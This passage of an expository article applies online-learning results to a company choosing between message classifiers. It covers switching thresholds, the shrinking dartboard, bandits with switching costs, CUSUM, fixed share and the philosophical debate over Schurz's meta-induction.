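If the challenger really is better and the two records start level, the challenger has gained h points on the incumbent by the time of the switch, so the company has lost exactly h points by waiting. The size of the challenger's advantage affects only how long this takes. A lead of 20 takes about 4,000 messages on average with an advantage of half a percentage point, and about 400 with an advantage of 5 percentage points.

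A very small h has a different disadvantage, since the company may drop the better classifier again after a little bad luck. In the earlier example, with accuracies of 95.5 and 95.0 per cent and 3 per cent disagreement, the better classifier wins 7 disagreements in 12. Once adopted, it will eventually fall h behind with probability q = (5/7)^(2h), which is 51 per cent for h = 1 but only 0.1 per cent for h = 10. The expected number of switches over an unlimited future is (1 + q)/(1 − q), and the expected number of extra errors is h times that.

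| Lead required, h | Switches between equals (10,000 disagreements) | Switches when the challenger is better | Extra errors when the challenger is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 8 | 1.1 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| 40 | 1 | 1.0 | 40.0 |

### The best width of a threshold

Suppose that one switch is as bad as c = 10 errors. If the classifiers are equal, the company should never switch. If the challenger is better by half a point from the beginning, the combined loss is lowest at h = 4, where the company can expect about 4.6 extra errors and 1.1 switches, equivalent to about 16 errors in all.

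A company does not usually know which of these cases it is in. Suppose the two classifiers are equal for N disagreements, and then the incumbent becomes worse for good. The part of the total cost that depends on h is

c × √(N/2π)/h + h

where the first term is the cost of needless switches and the second is the cost of delay. The sum is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

h = √(c × √(N/2π))

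With c = 10 and N = 10,000, the best h is about 20, and each term is then about 20 errors. Using half or twice that h raises the sum only from 40 to 50 errors, so the company does not need to know c or N precisely. The best h is about 6 if c = 1 and about 63 if c = 100. It grows slowly with N, doubling when N is 16 times as large. If the incumbent has only a one in four chance of becoming worse, delay matters less, and the best h for the original c and N is about 40.

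These values are far below what a significance test would require. After 10,000 disagreements, McNemar's test at the 5 per cent level requires a lead of 196. A lead of 20 could easily be luck at that point, but when a switch does as much harm as 10 errors, acting on that lead does less harm than waiting for proof.

The formula leaves out two losses that h does not affect. One is the loss from the justified switch at the end. The other comes from the lead that the incumbent has built up by chance when its decline begins. After 10,000 disagreements, this lead averages about 80 points. The challenger has to make up these points before it can build a lead of its own, which adds about 80 errors to the delay, four times as many as the best threshold adds.

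### Random choice with few switches

The calculation above assumes that errors are random. Machine-learning researchers have looked for rules that keep both regret and the number of switches low on every sequence. A company that uses exponential weights to draw a classifier at random for each message has a bound on its regret. But with the weights of 36.5, 33.2 and 30.3 per cent from the last section, it would switch classifiers on two thirds of messages.

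Geulen, Vöcking and Winkler, in *Regret Minimization for Online Buffering Problems Using the Weighted Majority Algorithm*, show how much harm frequent switching can do. They study buyers who store a commodity, such as drivers deciding when to fill the tank. In their example, two strategies stock up at different times, but only when the commodity is free. A buyer who picks one of the two at random at each step sometimes misses both strategies' purchases, runs out, and has to pay the full price. The buyer's regret therefore grows in proportion to the length of the game.

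Their remedy is called the Shrinking Dartboard. Applied to classifiers, it works like this.

1. The board is a disc with an equal sector for each classifier. The company throws a dart at random and uses the classifier whose sector it hits.
2. Whenever a classifier errs, its sector loses a fixed fraction η of its remaining area.
3. If the dart still lies inside what is left of its sector, the company keeps its classifier. If not, it throws a new dart at what is left of the whole board.

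At every step, the company's chance of using a given classifier equals that classifier's share of the remaining board, just as if it had thrown a new dart each time. Suppose there are two classifiers, η is 0.1, and A makes the first error. A's sector shrinks from 1 to 0.9, and its share of the board falls from 50 to 47.4 per cent. The company was using A with probability 0.5 and keeps it with probability 0.9, so the chance that it started with A and keeps it is 0.45. It throws again with probability 0.05, and the new dart hits A 47.4 per cent of the time, which adds 0.024. The total is 0.474, which equals A's new share. The company has very probably not switched, but its expected score is the same as with independent draws.

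If the best of m classifiers makes L* errors, the company's expected number of errors is at most (1 + η)L* + (ln m)/η, and Geulen and colleagues prove that the expected number of switches is at most 2ηL* + ln m. A smaller η means fewer switches but slower learning. For example, a company might have two classifiers that disagree on 10,000 cases, count each switch as 10 errors, and update the board only on disagreements. The better classifier is wrong on at most 5,000 of these cases. The η that minimizes the combined bound on errors and switches is then about 0.0026. With this η, the company can expect at most about 26 switches and 283 more errors than the better classifier makes, which together count as about 550 errors.

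*Efficient algorithms for online decision problems* (Kalai and Vempala, 2005) describes Follow the Lazy Leader, which achieves much the same by random rounding. For each classifier, the company draws a random starting number below, say, 100. If it draws 37 for A and 82 for B, A's series is 37, 137, 237 and so on, and B's is 82, 182, 282. The company rounds each error count up to the next number in its series and uses the classifier with the lowest result. If A has made 130 errors and B 125, the rounded counts are 137 and 182, so the company uses A, although A has made slightly more errors. Each error has only a 1 in 100 chance of changing a rounded count, and the company can switch only when a rounded count changes.

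Coarser rounding makes switches rarer, but it can also keep the company with a worse classifier for longer. Kalai and Vempala describe the same tradeoff for random noise, in which more noise makes the chooser harder to predict but slower to recognise a better option. *Prediction by Random-Walk Perturbation* (2013) lets the noise accumulate from round to round and also aims for regret of order √(n ln m) with few switches.

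In control engineering, switching between controllers can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable when used alone. Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, therefore draw controllers with probabilities set by exponential weights, but keep the current one as often as those probabilities allow. After each switch, they lock the choice for a minimum number of steps. Regret remains of order √(n ln m), and the machine's state stays within fixed limits. With the dartboard, an error that every classifier makes can lead to a new throw even though no classifier's share has changed. Their way of drawing avoids this small waste.

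### Why a fixed threshold has no such guarantee

A fixed threshold is a deterministic rule, so a sequence written out in advance can make the company wrong in every disagreement. With h = 20, the company loses the first 20 disagreements and switches, then switches again after every 40 more losses. After 10,000 disagreements, it has switched 250 times, and the better classifier has been right about 5,000 times. If each switch counts as 10 errors, the company has about 7,500 more errors than the better classifier, compared with at most 550 more for the dartboard. Raising h reduces the number of switches, but such a sequence can still make the company wrong every time.

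When random rounding or a dartboard determines the switches, someone who writes the sequence in advance cannot know when a switch will come. The chance of a switch at any given disagreement is small whatever the history, so no sequence can cause frequent switches or make the company wrong every time.

On ordinary data, the guarantee comes with many extra errors. If the challenger is better by half a point, as in the example above, the dartboard with η = 0.0026 makes about 265 extra errors over 10,000 disagreements before the weights have largely moved to the better classifier, while a threshold of 20 makes about 20. When the two classifiers are equally accurate, the dartboard switches about 6 times and the threshold twice. The threshold is better in both cases, so a company whose messages do not depend on its choice of classifier has little reason to prefer the dartboard.

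The guarantee for random laziness does not cover senders who react to the classifier in use, either. It covers only sequences fixed in advance, including deliberately difficult ones. Altschuler and Talwar (2018), in *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching*, show that when switches are penalized or limited, an opponent who sees the chooser's past choices can force regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If a company draws one classifier per day, for example, senders can find out which one they have to beat. The company could prevent this by switching often, but it would then incur the switching penalties.

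### A limited number of switches

Altschuler and Talwar also consider a company that chooses among m classifiers and may switch at most S times in n rounds. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the best possible regret is (n ln m)/S when S is below √(n ln m), and it stays at √(n ln m) for higher limits. For two classifiers and 10,000 disagreements, a limit of 10 switches gives a regret of about 690, a limit of 40 gives about 170, and any limit above 83 gives about 83.

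In their proof that no rule can do better, an opponent divides the game into blocks and tosses a coin for each classifier in each block to decide whether it will be right or wrong throughout. After the first message of a block, the company can see which classifiers are right in that block, but it can use this knowledge only by switching. If there are many more blocks than permitted switches, the company has to keep its current classifier through most of the blocks in which that classifier is wrong.

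When switches are unlimited but cost c each, the best total cost is of order √(c × n ln m), with about √(n ln m/c) switches. At c = 10, this formula gives 26 switches for the example, which agrees with the limit for the dartboard. A company with a strict limit on switches can't rely on the dartboard alone, because it keeps the number of switches low only on average. Altschuler and Talwar solve this by restarting a random rule with new random numbers each time it uses up a fixed allowance, which keeps the total low with high probability.

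### When the company sees only one classifier's results

A company that runs only the incumbent learns nothing about the challenger until it switches. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after slot machines, whose players see only what the machine they chose pays out. Without switching costs, this restriction matters fairly little, because regret over n rounds still grows as √n for a fixed number of options. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proves that regret must grow roughly as n^(2/3) when each switch has a cost. For a million rounds, n^(2/3) is 10,000, ten times √n.

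The proof uses a sequence in which the losses of all options rise and fall together, while one option is always better by a tiny fixed amount. A company that stays with one classifier sees its losses change but can't tell whether the messages have become harder to classify or the classifier is a poor one. It can find out only by switching and comparing the losses just before and after.

The difficult part of the proof is choosing the common movement. If it were independent noise in each round, the company could average the noise away by using each classifier for a long stretch and switching just once. If it were an ordinary random walk, the losses would drift outside the range from 0 to 1. Dekel and colleagues instead let each round's value depend on one earlier round, which may be 1, 2, 4, 8 or more rounds back. Round 180, for example, takes the value of round 176 plus fresh noise. This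 keeps the losses in range, and the company learns only a little from each switch. It must either make about n^(2/3) switches or fail to identify the better classifier, which adds about as much to its total loss as those switches would.

This result describes how the penalty grows over very long games. The proven minimum for two options and a million rounds is only about 6 points, so a company should not expect a penalty of 10,000.

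A simple rule comes close to the lower bound by dividing the game into blocks of about n^(1/3) rounds and keeping to one option within each block. For years, researchers did not know whether its rate could be improved. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) shows that the best possible rate for m options is lower by a factor of about log^(2/3)(n/m). Gan's rule makes up to four switches at random times within each block and compares average losses before and after a switch, over windows of 1, 2, 4 and more rounds. The results nearest the switch count most, because conditions have had the least time to change between them.

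Some companies see the results of some unused classifiers but not others. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2026) study this kind of feedback in *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs*, where they mention replacing a deployed model as an example of a costly switch. They show that regret of order √n is still possible, up to logarithmic factors, exactly when at least one option in every pair reveals the results of both. Having an option that reveals everything is neither sufficient nor necessary. If A and B each reveal only their own results, and a third option reveals all three, the rate is n^(2/3), because the company can't compare A with B while using either. If A reveals A and B, B reveals B and C, and C reveals C and A, the rate is √n even though no option reveals everything.

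The smallest case has two options, one that reveals the results of both and one that reveals nothing. Suppose a company can either rely on its classifier or have people review each message. Review reveals the truth but counts as a tenth of an error per message. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' rule normally uses the classifier. In each round, it starts a trial of review with a small probability of about 1/√n, and it continues the trial only while review has had the lower total loss since the trial began.

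For a million messages, the company would start a review about once every thousand messages. If the classifier is right on the first message, the review has already added more loss than it saved, and it ends at once. If the classifier is wrong, the review has saved nine tenths of an error and continues for nine more messages, or longer if it finds another mistake. Each completed review adds at most one error's worth of loss and two switches. If the classifier has become much worse, one of the reviews will never end.

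## When the best predictor changes over time

Users pick up new slang, vendors retrain their classifiers, and senders look for wordings that get through, so the classifier that was best in spring may not be best in autumn. A track record that goes back to the first message responds slowly to these changes, as with Schurz's threshold, and may not describe any period correctly.

Suppose 10,000 messages arrive in five phases of 2,000. In phases 1, 3 and 5, classifier A is right on 95 per cent of messages and B on 85 per cent. In phases 2 and 4, the rates are swapped. In every phase, only the better classifier is right on 13 per cent of messages, and only the worse one is right on 3 per cent. A finishes with 9,100 right answers and B with 8,900. A's overall rate of 91 per cent doesn't match its rate in any phase. Imitate-the-best also scores about 9,100, because A leads by 200 after the first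 phase and B draws level only at the end of the second, just as A becomes the better classifier again. A company that always used the better classifier would score 9,500.

Imitate-the-best has almost no regret here because regret compares it only with the best single classifier. *Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction* repeats a warning from the machine-learning literature that this measure can become practically meaningless when conditions change and every fixed choice does poorly overall. In *Combining strategies efficiently*, Koolen (2011) describes rules that compete with sequences of predictors instead. These rules can track local trends, whereas a rule that competes with the best constant predictor learns the global trend.

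### Windows and discounting

The simplest remedy is a sliding window, which compares the classifiers only on the last W messages. Suppose W is 1,000, the switching threshold is 0.03, and A and B have both been right on 95 per cent of messages when A, the one in use, drops to 85 per cent. After t more messages, B's expected lead within the window is 0.10t correct predictions. A switch requires a lead of more than 30 (0.03 × 1,000), which takes about 300 messages and 30 extra errors, regardless of how long the record was before the drop.

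The high threshold guards against noise in the short window. If the two classifiers disagreed on 6 per cent of messages before the drop, the difference between their success rates over 1,000 messages has a standard error of 0.0077. A threshold of 0.03 is then about 3.9 standard errors, and one of 0.01 is about 1.3. The lower threshold would detect the drop after 100 messages, but between two equally good classifiers it would also cause a false switch every few thousand messages, compared with roughly one every two million for the higher threshold.

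The next table compares windows of different lengths, with the threshold at three standard errors and, as before, 6 per cent disagreement and a drop of 10 points.

| Window | Threshold (points) | Messages before the switch | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4.6 | 116 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 232 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 0.73 | 735 | 73 |
| 100,000 | 0.23 | 2,324 | 232 |

Short windows look best in this table only because the drop is large. They often fail to distinguish classifiers that differ by a small, steady amount, because they discard older evidence. The earlier pair had success rates of 95.5 and 95.0 per cent and disagreed on 3 per cent of messages. Using the whole record, imitate-the-best makes about three extra errors in total on this pair. With a window of 1,000 messages, it uses the worse classifier about 18 per cent of the time, which adds nearly one error per thousand messages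 for as long as the system runs. With a window of 10,000, it uses the worse one only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

Windows also have an odd side effect. If A had a bad hour 1,000 messages ago, its success rate jumps when that hour drops out of the window, and this can trigger a switch although nothing has happened today. Discounting avoids the jump by letting old results fade. After each message, the company multiplies B's lead so far by a number γ slightly below 1 and then adds the latest difference in score:

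new lead = γ × old lead + (B's score − A's score)

Multiplying the lead by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average difference per message. With γ = 0.998, a result counts half as much after about 350 messages, and the average is about as noisy as one over a 1,000-message window. After the 10-point drop, the discounted average passes 0.03 in about 180 messages, compared with 300 for the window, because the newest results count most. But discounting causes about twice as many false switches, and it is slower than the window if the drop is only slightly larger than the threshold.

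Both methods do worse when the incumbent really was better before the change. At the end of phase 1 in the five-phase example, A leads by 100 within a window of 1,000. Each new message then moves the expected lead towards B by 0.1, as does each old message that leaves the window, so B needs 650 messages to get 30 ahead. With the window, the company makes 65 extra errors after each of the four changes and scores about 9,240. Discounting takes about 520 messages to switch after each change and scores about 9,290.

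### Detecting the change itself

A window adjusts to a change only as old evidence drops out of it. A test for change instead compares the recent disagreements with the earlier ones. The classic one is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for industrial quality control. A version for two classifiers works as follows.

1. Start a sum at 0.
2. When only the challenger is right, add 1. When only the incumbent is right, subtract 2, but never let the sum fall below 0.
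3. When the sum reaches a limit h, switch, exchange the roles of incumbent and challenger, and start again from 0.

Subtracting 2 for each loss makes the sum fall by an average of 0.5 per disagreement while the classifiers are equally accurate. If the incumbent's accuracy falls by 10 points, as above, the challenger wins 13 of every 16 disagreements and the sum rises by an average of 0.44 per disagreement. A win for the challenger is 1.625 times as probable after the drop as before it, and a loss is 0.375 times as probable. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.49 and −0.98, which is why a loss counts twice as much as a win.

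The floor at 0 erases any lead the incumbent had. Under a count threshold, the challenger would first have to make up that lead, even if the incumbent had gained it by chance.

For a disagreement rate of 6 per cent before the drop and 16 per cent after it, the expected values are:

| Limit h | Messages before the switch | Extra errors | Messages between false switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 | 5.5 | 870 |
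| 10 | 125 | 12.5 | 12,100 |
| 15 | 196 | 19.6 | 139,000 |
| 20 | 267 | 26.7 | 1.5 million |

Raising h by 5 adds about 70 messages to the delay but makes false switches at least 11 times rarer. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no test with the same frequency of false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM, if one knows the probabilities before and after the change.

That proviso matters because the company has to guess the size of the drop. If A falls by only 2 points, B wins 5 of every 8 disagreements, too few to make the sum rise on average. With h = 20, the switch then takes about 7,600 messages and 152 extra errors. Subtracting 1 instead of 2 would help with small drops, but two equal classifiers would then produce a false switch about every 7,000 messages. The test also gives no signal if both classifiers get worse together. That is appropriate for choosing between them,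 but a company will want a separate check for when every classifier in the pool is failing.

In the five-phase example, a CUSUM rule with h = 10 makes about 12.5 extra errors after each change, for a score of about 9,450.

### Fixed share

CUSUM still follows one predictor at a time and chooses it deterministically, so someone can construct a sequence that makes it wrong every time the predictors disagree. Fixed share, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published in 1998, has a guarantee that holds for all sequences. It adds one step to exponential weighting.

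1. After each round, multiply every predictor's weight by exp(−η × loss), as before.
2. Take a small fraction α of every weight and divide the total equally among all m predictors.

The second step keeps every predictor's share of the weight at or above α/m. Suppose η is 0.1 and B trails A by 500 points. Under ordinary exponential weighting, B has to gain 500 points on A before their weights are equal. With α = 0.001 and two classifiers, B always has at least 0.05 per cent of the weight, so it needs to gain only about 76 points, however far behind it was.

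The guarantee compares the rule with any sequence of predictors that switches k times in n rounds. For a convex loss and suitable values of α and η, the rule's total score falls short of that sequence's by at most

√( n/2 × [(k + 1) ln m + k ln(n/k) + k] )

With no switches (k = 0), the last two terms are zero and the limit is the usual √(n ln m/2). For three predictors and 10,000 rounds, the limit is 74 with no switches, 249 with one, 498 with five and 915 with twenty.

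The extra terms arise because the times of the switches are not known in advance. One could treat every possible sequence of predictors as a single predictor and apply exponential weights to all of them. With three predictors, 10,000 rounds and five switches, there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ such sequences, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 46, which would give a limit of 479. Fixed share does nearly as well and stores only three weights. Its sharing step has the same effect as giving every sequence a starting weight, with smaller weights for sequences that switch often.

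As before, the limits are much lower for classifiers that output labels and seldom disagree, if the company draws its label at random and updates the weights only on disagreements. With 450 disagreements among three classifiers, the limit for five switches is 88 errors instead of 498. In the five-phase example, A and B disagree on about 1,600 messages and the best sequence switches four times. The limit is therefore 159 errors, and fixed share has an expected score of at least 9,341, which is more than either classifier achieves alone.

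| Rule in the five-phase example | Right answers out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| A throughout | 9,100 |
| Imitate-the-best on the whole record | about 9,100 |
| Window of 1,000, threshold 0.03 | about 9,240 |
| Discounting with γ = 0.998, threshold 0.03 | about 9,290 |
| CUSUM with h = 10 | about 9,450 |
| Fixed share | at least 9,341 |
| The better classifier in every phase | 9,500 |

The fixed-share figure is a worst-case limit, while the others are estimates for ordinary random errors, so fixed share may well do better than the table shows. However, the limit assumes the company chose α and η knowing roughly how many changes to expect.

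With bandit feedback, a classifier that isn't being used can improve unnoticed, so the rule has to keep trying the others. *Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction* reports that a bandit rule called Exp3.S has regret of order √(k·m·n·log(mn)) against sequences with k switches, but k must be known in advance to set its parameters. When each option's results are random and their distribution changes from time to time, a 2019 algorithm by Peter Auer, Pratik Gajane and Ronald Ortner achieves nearly the same rate without needing k in advance, by testing for changes as it runs.

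Schurz applies fixed share to a version of Nelson Goodman's "grue" problem. In 1955 Goodman pointed out that every emerald seen so far has been green, but also "grue", meaning green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The same evidence therefore also seems to support predicting that emeralds examined after that date will be blue. In a prediction game, the counterpart is a method that copies one predictor until a set round and another after it. There are far too many such methods to add to the pool individually. Schurz states in his lectures that a fixed-share version of exponential weighting is nevertheless access-optimal relative to all of them, as long as the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

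That condition is there because the bound above, divided by n, shrinks to zero only if k/n does. For a method that changes between two predictors every 100 rounds, the bound stays at about 0.18 per round however large n gets.

### Predictors that are still learning

The best predictor can change even when the kind of messages stays the same. Suppose A is right on 95 per cent of messages throughout, while B learns from the messages it sees and is right on 90 per cent of the first 10,000 and 96 per cent after that. The company should switch to B after 10,000 messages. But by then B has made 500 fewer correct predictions than A, and because it gains only one per hundred messages, it needs another 50,000 messages to catch up. A company that chooses by total correct predictions will stay with A until then and make 500 unnecessary errors.

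Tim van Erven, Peter Grünwald and Steven de Rooij named this the catch-up phenomenon. One of their examples is predicting the text of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* letter by letter. A model that uses the two preceding letters has many more probabilities to learn than one that uses a single letter, so it predicts worse at first and better later. Standard Bayesian methods weight models by how well they have predicted the whole text so far, so they keep favouring the simple model long after the complex one has begun to predict better.

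Their remedy, the switch distribution, puts some initial probability on sequences that begin with one model and change to another. It resembles fixed share, except that switches become less probable over time. This suits models that improve with data, since one expects to switch to the complex model once and stay there. A messaging company facing drift, however, has no reason to expect changes to become rarer.

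A window helps here too. With a window of 10,000 messages and the threshold of 0.73 points from the first table, the company would switch to B about 9,600 messages after B became better. The delay would cause about 96 extra errors instead of 500.

### Schurz and Thorn on changing environments

Schurz and Thorn address drift in *The Revenge of Ecological Rationality* (2016). Ecological rationality is a research programme in psychology that matches simple rules, such as take-the-best, to the environments where they work. Schurz explains in an earlier account of the argument that the programme has trouble when environments change. Following a complete list of which method to use in which environment would be a universally best method, but learning theory shows that no such method exists. People also often can't recognise that the environment has changed, so they have to learn from track records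 which method works in which phase.

The paper compares one-favourite rules, Franklin's rule and attractivity weighting, and none of them is best in every environment, which is the "revenge" in its title. In one of its simulations, predictors like the systematic deceivers defeat a one-favourite rule. Thorn and Schurz, in *Attractivity Weighting*, give everyday cases with a similar structure, such as gathering berries or fishing. If everyone goes to the place with the best past yield, each gets little. Attractivity weighting keeps its guarantee in such cases, but it does better than Franklin's rule in some environments and worse in others.

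Under drift, the guarantee for attractivity weighting is weak. In the five-phase example, it promises only something close to A's 9,100.

Schurz and Thorn recommend keeping attractivity weighting and adding to its pool any rule that does better than it in certain environments. Thorn and Schurz later tested how much the larger pool harms short-run performance, using 20 real data sets on subjects such as house prices and rainfall. Attractivity weighting with three other combining rules in its pool stayed close to the best rule from early on. However, they presented the cases in random order, so there was no drift to track.

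The messaging company can use the same idea by adding the CUSUM rule to A and B as a third classifier. On the five-phase messages, exponential weighting with random draws then has an expected score at most 30 points below that of the best of the three. If the CUSUM rule scores 9,450, the expected score is at least 9,420. If the messages arrive in an order on which CUSUM performs poorly, the expected score is still at most 30 points below that of the better of A and B.

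## What the optimality theorems justify

Schurz's critics mostly accept the proofs behind the weighting rules but question what follows from them. Schurz concludes first that a rule with a guarantee relative to its whole pool is reasonable to use. He then concludes that we may also rely on ordinary induction, because it has the best record so far and the rule therefore now favours it. A company would take a similar second step if it reasoned that it should use classifier A because exponential weighting is optimal and A has the best record.

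### Which predictors belong in the pool

According to Sterkenburg, Eckhart Arnold objected in 2010 that optimal rules do not generally exist for infinite pools. For example, suppose a pool contains, for every finite string of 0s and 1s, a predictor that outputs that string and then 0s forever. Suppose also that each event is 1 if the chooser has just predicted 0.5 or less, and 0 otherwise. The chooser's absolute loss is then at least 0.5 in every round. But after any number of rounds, some predictor in the pool has been right every time, so the gap between the best predictor's success rate and the chooser's is always at least 0.5.

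Schurz replies that people can only consider finitely many methods, an assumption that *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* (Bakshi, 2025) traces to Schurz's 2019 book. But people also keep inventing new methods. *The Metainductive Justification of Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2022) argues that Schurz's argument needs a kind of optimality that can deal with a growing pool of methods.

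Schurz's extension of exponential weighting to growing pools partly meets this demand. Schurz (2023, *In Search for Optimal Methods*) gives the limit on the pool's growth as m(n)/eⁿ → 0, where m(n) is the number of predictors in round n. This limit is slightly too loose. A pool that doubles every round satisfies it, because 2 is less than e, but the bound of 1.77 × √(ln m(n)/n) then stays at 1.47. Success rates can't differ by more than 1, so a bound of 1.47 guarantees nothing. The bound shrinks to zero only if ln m(n)/n does, and a company that adds one classifier a month easily meets that condition.

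Crediting a newcomer such as classifier D with the rule's own past score is a convention that makes regret relative to D count only from the day D joined. It does not estimate how D would have done before then. The company could instead run D on the old messages and use its actual score. In his article on inductive generalizations, Schurz accepts such after-the-fact predictions as evidence, provided nobody used the predicted events to design the method. A vendor who trained D on some of the same messages would violate that condition.

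When classifiers are nearly equal, which ones are in the pool can matter more than the rule for choosing among them. If the measured rates are accurate, using A instead of C gains at most 0.2 percentage points, while adding a classifier that is right on 96 per cent of messages could gain almost a point. Schurz likewise recommends applying meta-induction on top of a set of methods that one keeps trying to improve.

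### From the rule to its current leader

Sterkenburg distinguishes favouring a predictor from following it. A rule may give one predictor the largest weight and still contradict it, because the others together outweigh it. This happens when only A, the classifier with the best record, labels a message harmful. With the exponential weights given earlier, the weighted average is 0.365, so the rule leans towards "not harmful".

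The argument for following the leader therefore holds only when the leader is far ahead. For A to have 95 per cent of the weight while B and C are level with each other, it would need a lead of 39 messages after 1,000 (3.9 percentage points), 123 after 10,000 (1.2 points) or 388 after 100,000 (0.4 points). When the leads are as small as A's actual ones, the theorem supports the mixture and gives no special support to A.

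In *Crossing Levels*, Henderson (2023) denies that even a large lead would be enough. She argues that if a coin toss happens to give the same forecast as careful scientific reasoning, the agreement does not justify tossing coins. Justification could pass from one method to another if we had good reason to expect them to agree, for instance because they work in a similar way. But a weighting rule does well because it can draw on any successful predictor, whereas a method of predicting events does well because of how the world is structured.

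Sterkenburg accepts the transfer when the lead is large enough, so this point remains in dispute. The dispute doesn't affect a company that uses the weighting rule itself. A company that cites the theorem to justify installing A and turning off B and C has a more basic problem, because the guarantee requires the company to keep seeing B's and C's predictions.

### How long the support lasts

Sterkenburg argues that even when the leader is far ahead, the theorem supports following it only "for now", or perhaps for some further rounds, depending on the size of the lead. If A and B disagree on 3 per cent of messages, their next disagreement comes after about 33 messages on average, and it could erase A's lead of one message.

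Schurz separates two versions of this objection. If "for now" means "given the present evidence", he accepts it as harmless, because new evidence can overturn any scientific theory. He takes more seriously the objection that meta-induction supports a forecast of only the next event.

Schurz's answer uses a property called exchangeability. Forecasts are exchangeable if they depend on how often each kind of event has occurred but not on the order of events. For example, if 3 of the first 10 messages were harmful, an exchangeable forecast gives every later message the same probability of being harmful, no matter which 3 they were. Schurz argues that we may project frequencies beyond the next event under three conditions.

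1. The weighting rule's combined forecasts are approximately exchangeable in all the prediction games people have tried.
2. There have been many such games, with varied sequences and with forecasts of distant events as well as the next one. Otherwise someone could produce the result by adding artificial predictors to the pool.
3. The pool contains a predictor that projects observed frequencies and, for each possible event, one that always gives that event a high probability.

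The constant predictors in the third condition help detect change. Suppose the probability of an event will jump from 0.1 to 0.9 50 rounds from now. The predictor that always predicts the event will do badly in games about the near future and well in those about the distant future. The combined forecast will then vary with how far ahead the event is, which violates the first condition.

This justifies generalizations only over periods for which people can test forecasts. Schurz thinks most biologists who say all ravens are black are talking about the next 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 years. A claim about all eternity, such as that salt always dissolves in water, needs an inference to the best explanation, which he says is harder to justify than induction.

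He adds that the method also applies to forecasts of success rates, which is the version a company needs. The company can check how well a classifier's lead in one stretch of messages has predicted its lead 1,000 or 50,000 messages later. In the five-phase example, the better classifier is always the worse one exactly 2,000 messages later, so a large lead for A is a good reason to use it for the next hundred messages but not for the next ten thousand.

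### Averages over all possible sequences

According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all learning methods have the same expected score on cases they have not yet seen when we average over every possible sequence of events, as Wolpert (2021) explains in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*. This result is consistent with the regret bounds, as a small example shows.

Suppose a company starts with A, and A and B disagree on four messages. Averaged over the 16 possible patterns of which classifier is right, staying with A gets two of the four messages right, and so does the version of imitate-the-best that keeps the incumbent in a tie. Their average regret is also the same, 0.75, but it is distributed differently.

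| Regret | Patterns if the company stays with A | Patterns under imitate-the-best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

If B is right all four times, staying with A scores 0 and imitate-the-best scores 3. Imitate-the-best offsets this gain by scoring slightly lower than staying with A on other patterns. Wolpert attributes the advantage of meta-induction to this kind of correlation between the errors of different methods on the same sequence. He calls such comparisons "head-to-head" and holds that, under the usual formulations of Bayesian decision theory, they give no reason to prefer one method to another.

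Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that the theorems depend on treating all sequences as equally probable. Wolpert denies this, since the result also holds if we average over all possible probability distributions on sequences. Schurz answers that averaging over all distributions amounts to treating all sequences as equally probable. He is right about distributions on whole sequences, but his illustration, which averages over all possible biases of a coin, works only for a single toss. Over many tosses, averaging over biases favours induction. After 9 heads in 10 tosses, for example, it gives a probability of 10/12 that the next toss is heads.

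If all sequences are equally probable, events behave like tosses of a fair coin, and every predictor that cannot see the future will almost certainly be right half the time in the long run. The assumption therefore gives a total probability of zero to the uncountably many worlds in which intelligent prediction could succeed in the long run. For the short run, Schurz cites simulations he ran with Thorn. In these, attractivity-based weighting had a small regret, but it reached high success rates where events were regular and avoided large losses where they were not, while other methods may achieve only one of the two.

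The loss function matters too. The square loss favors cautious forecasts even when all sequences of 0s and 1s have equal weight. Always predicting 0.5 loses 0.25 per round, while predicting 0 or 1 loses 0.5 per round on average over those sequences.

Wolpert's average roughly describes a choice among nearly equal classifiers. Treating all patterns of disagreement as equally probable amounts to assuming that A and B are equally accurate and err independently. Under that assumption, no rule can improve the company's expected score, so any reason to prefer one must come from the chance that the assumption is false. The company has such a reason if it thinks its current classifier is more likely to become less accurate than to alternate regularly with its rival in being correct.

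Wolpert also proves that, for some probability distributions, choosing the method with the worst record beats guessing, while choosing the one with the best record does worse than guessing. For example, when A and B take turns being right, a rule that always uses the classifier with the worse record can be right every time. Schurz replies that the meta-inductive rule can include this contrary rule in its pool of methods, and its success rate will then approach the contrary rule's.

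Wolpert considers the guarantees weak for real science because scientists rarely change theories and compare only a few at a time. The rarity of changes is a reasonable concern, though it matters less for a company that can reconsider its choice of classifier after every message. But comparing fewer theories makes the bounds stronger.

### More than one optimal rule

Sterkenburg points out that infinitely many rules are optimal in the long run, and that for any possible prediction today, at least one of them makes it. Long-run optimality alone would therefore justify every possible prediction. The limits on short-run regret rule out the worst of these rules but still leave more than one. In the earlier example, attractivity weighting gave 0.825 for one message and exponential weighting gave 0.588, though both rules are access-optimal. Schurz recommends the version with the lowest worst-case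 limit, while granting that other versions do better in particular environments. He has also proved that this version dominates every one-favourite rule, meaning that it is never worse in the long run and is sometimes better.

The company can also choose the starting weights. Exponential weighting is still access-optimal if it starts with 90 per cent of the weight on B and 5 per cent each on A and C. Over 10,000 rounds with η at 0.03, these weights lower the limit on regret relative to B from 74 points to about 41, but raise the limit relative to A or C to about 138. This is like giving B a head start of 97 points. Sterkenburg prefers equal weights because they give the best limit that holds for every predictor.

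### Predictors with identical records

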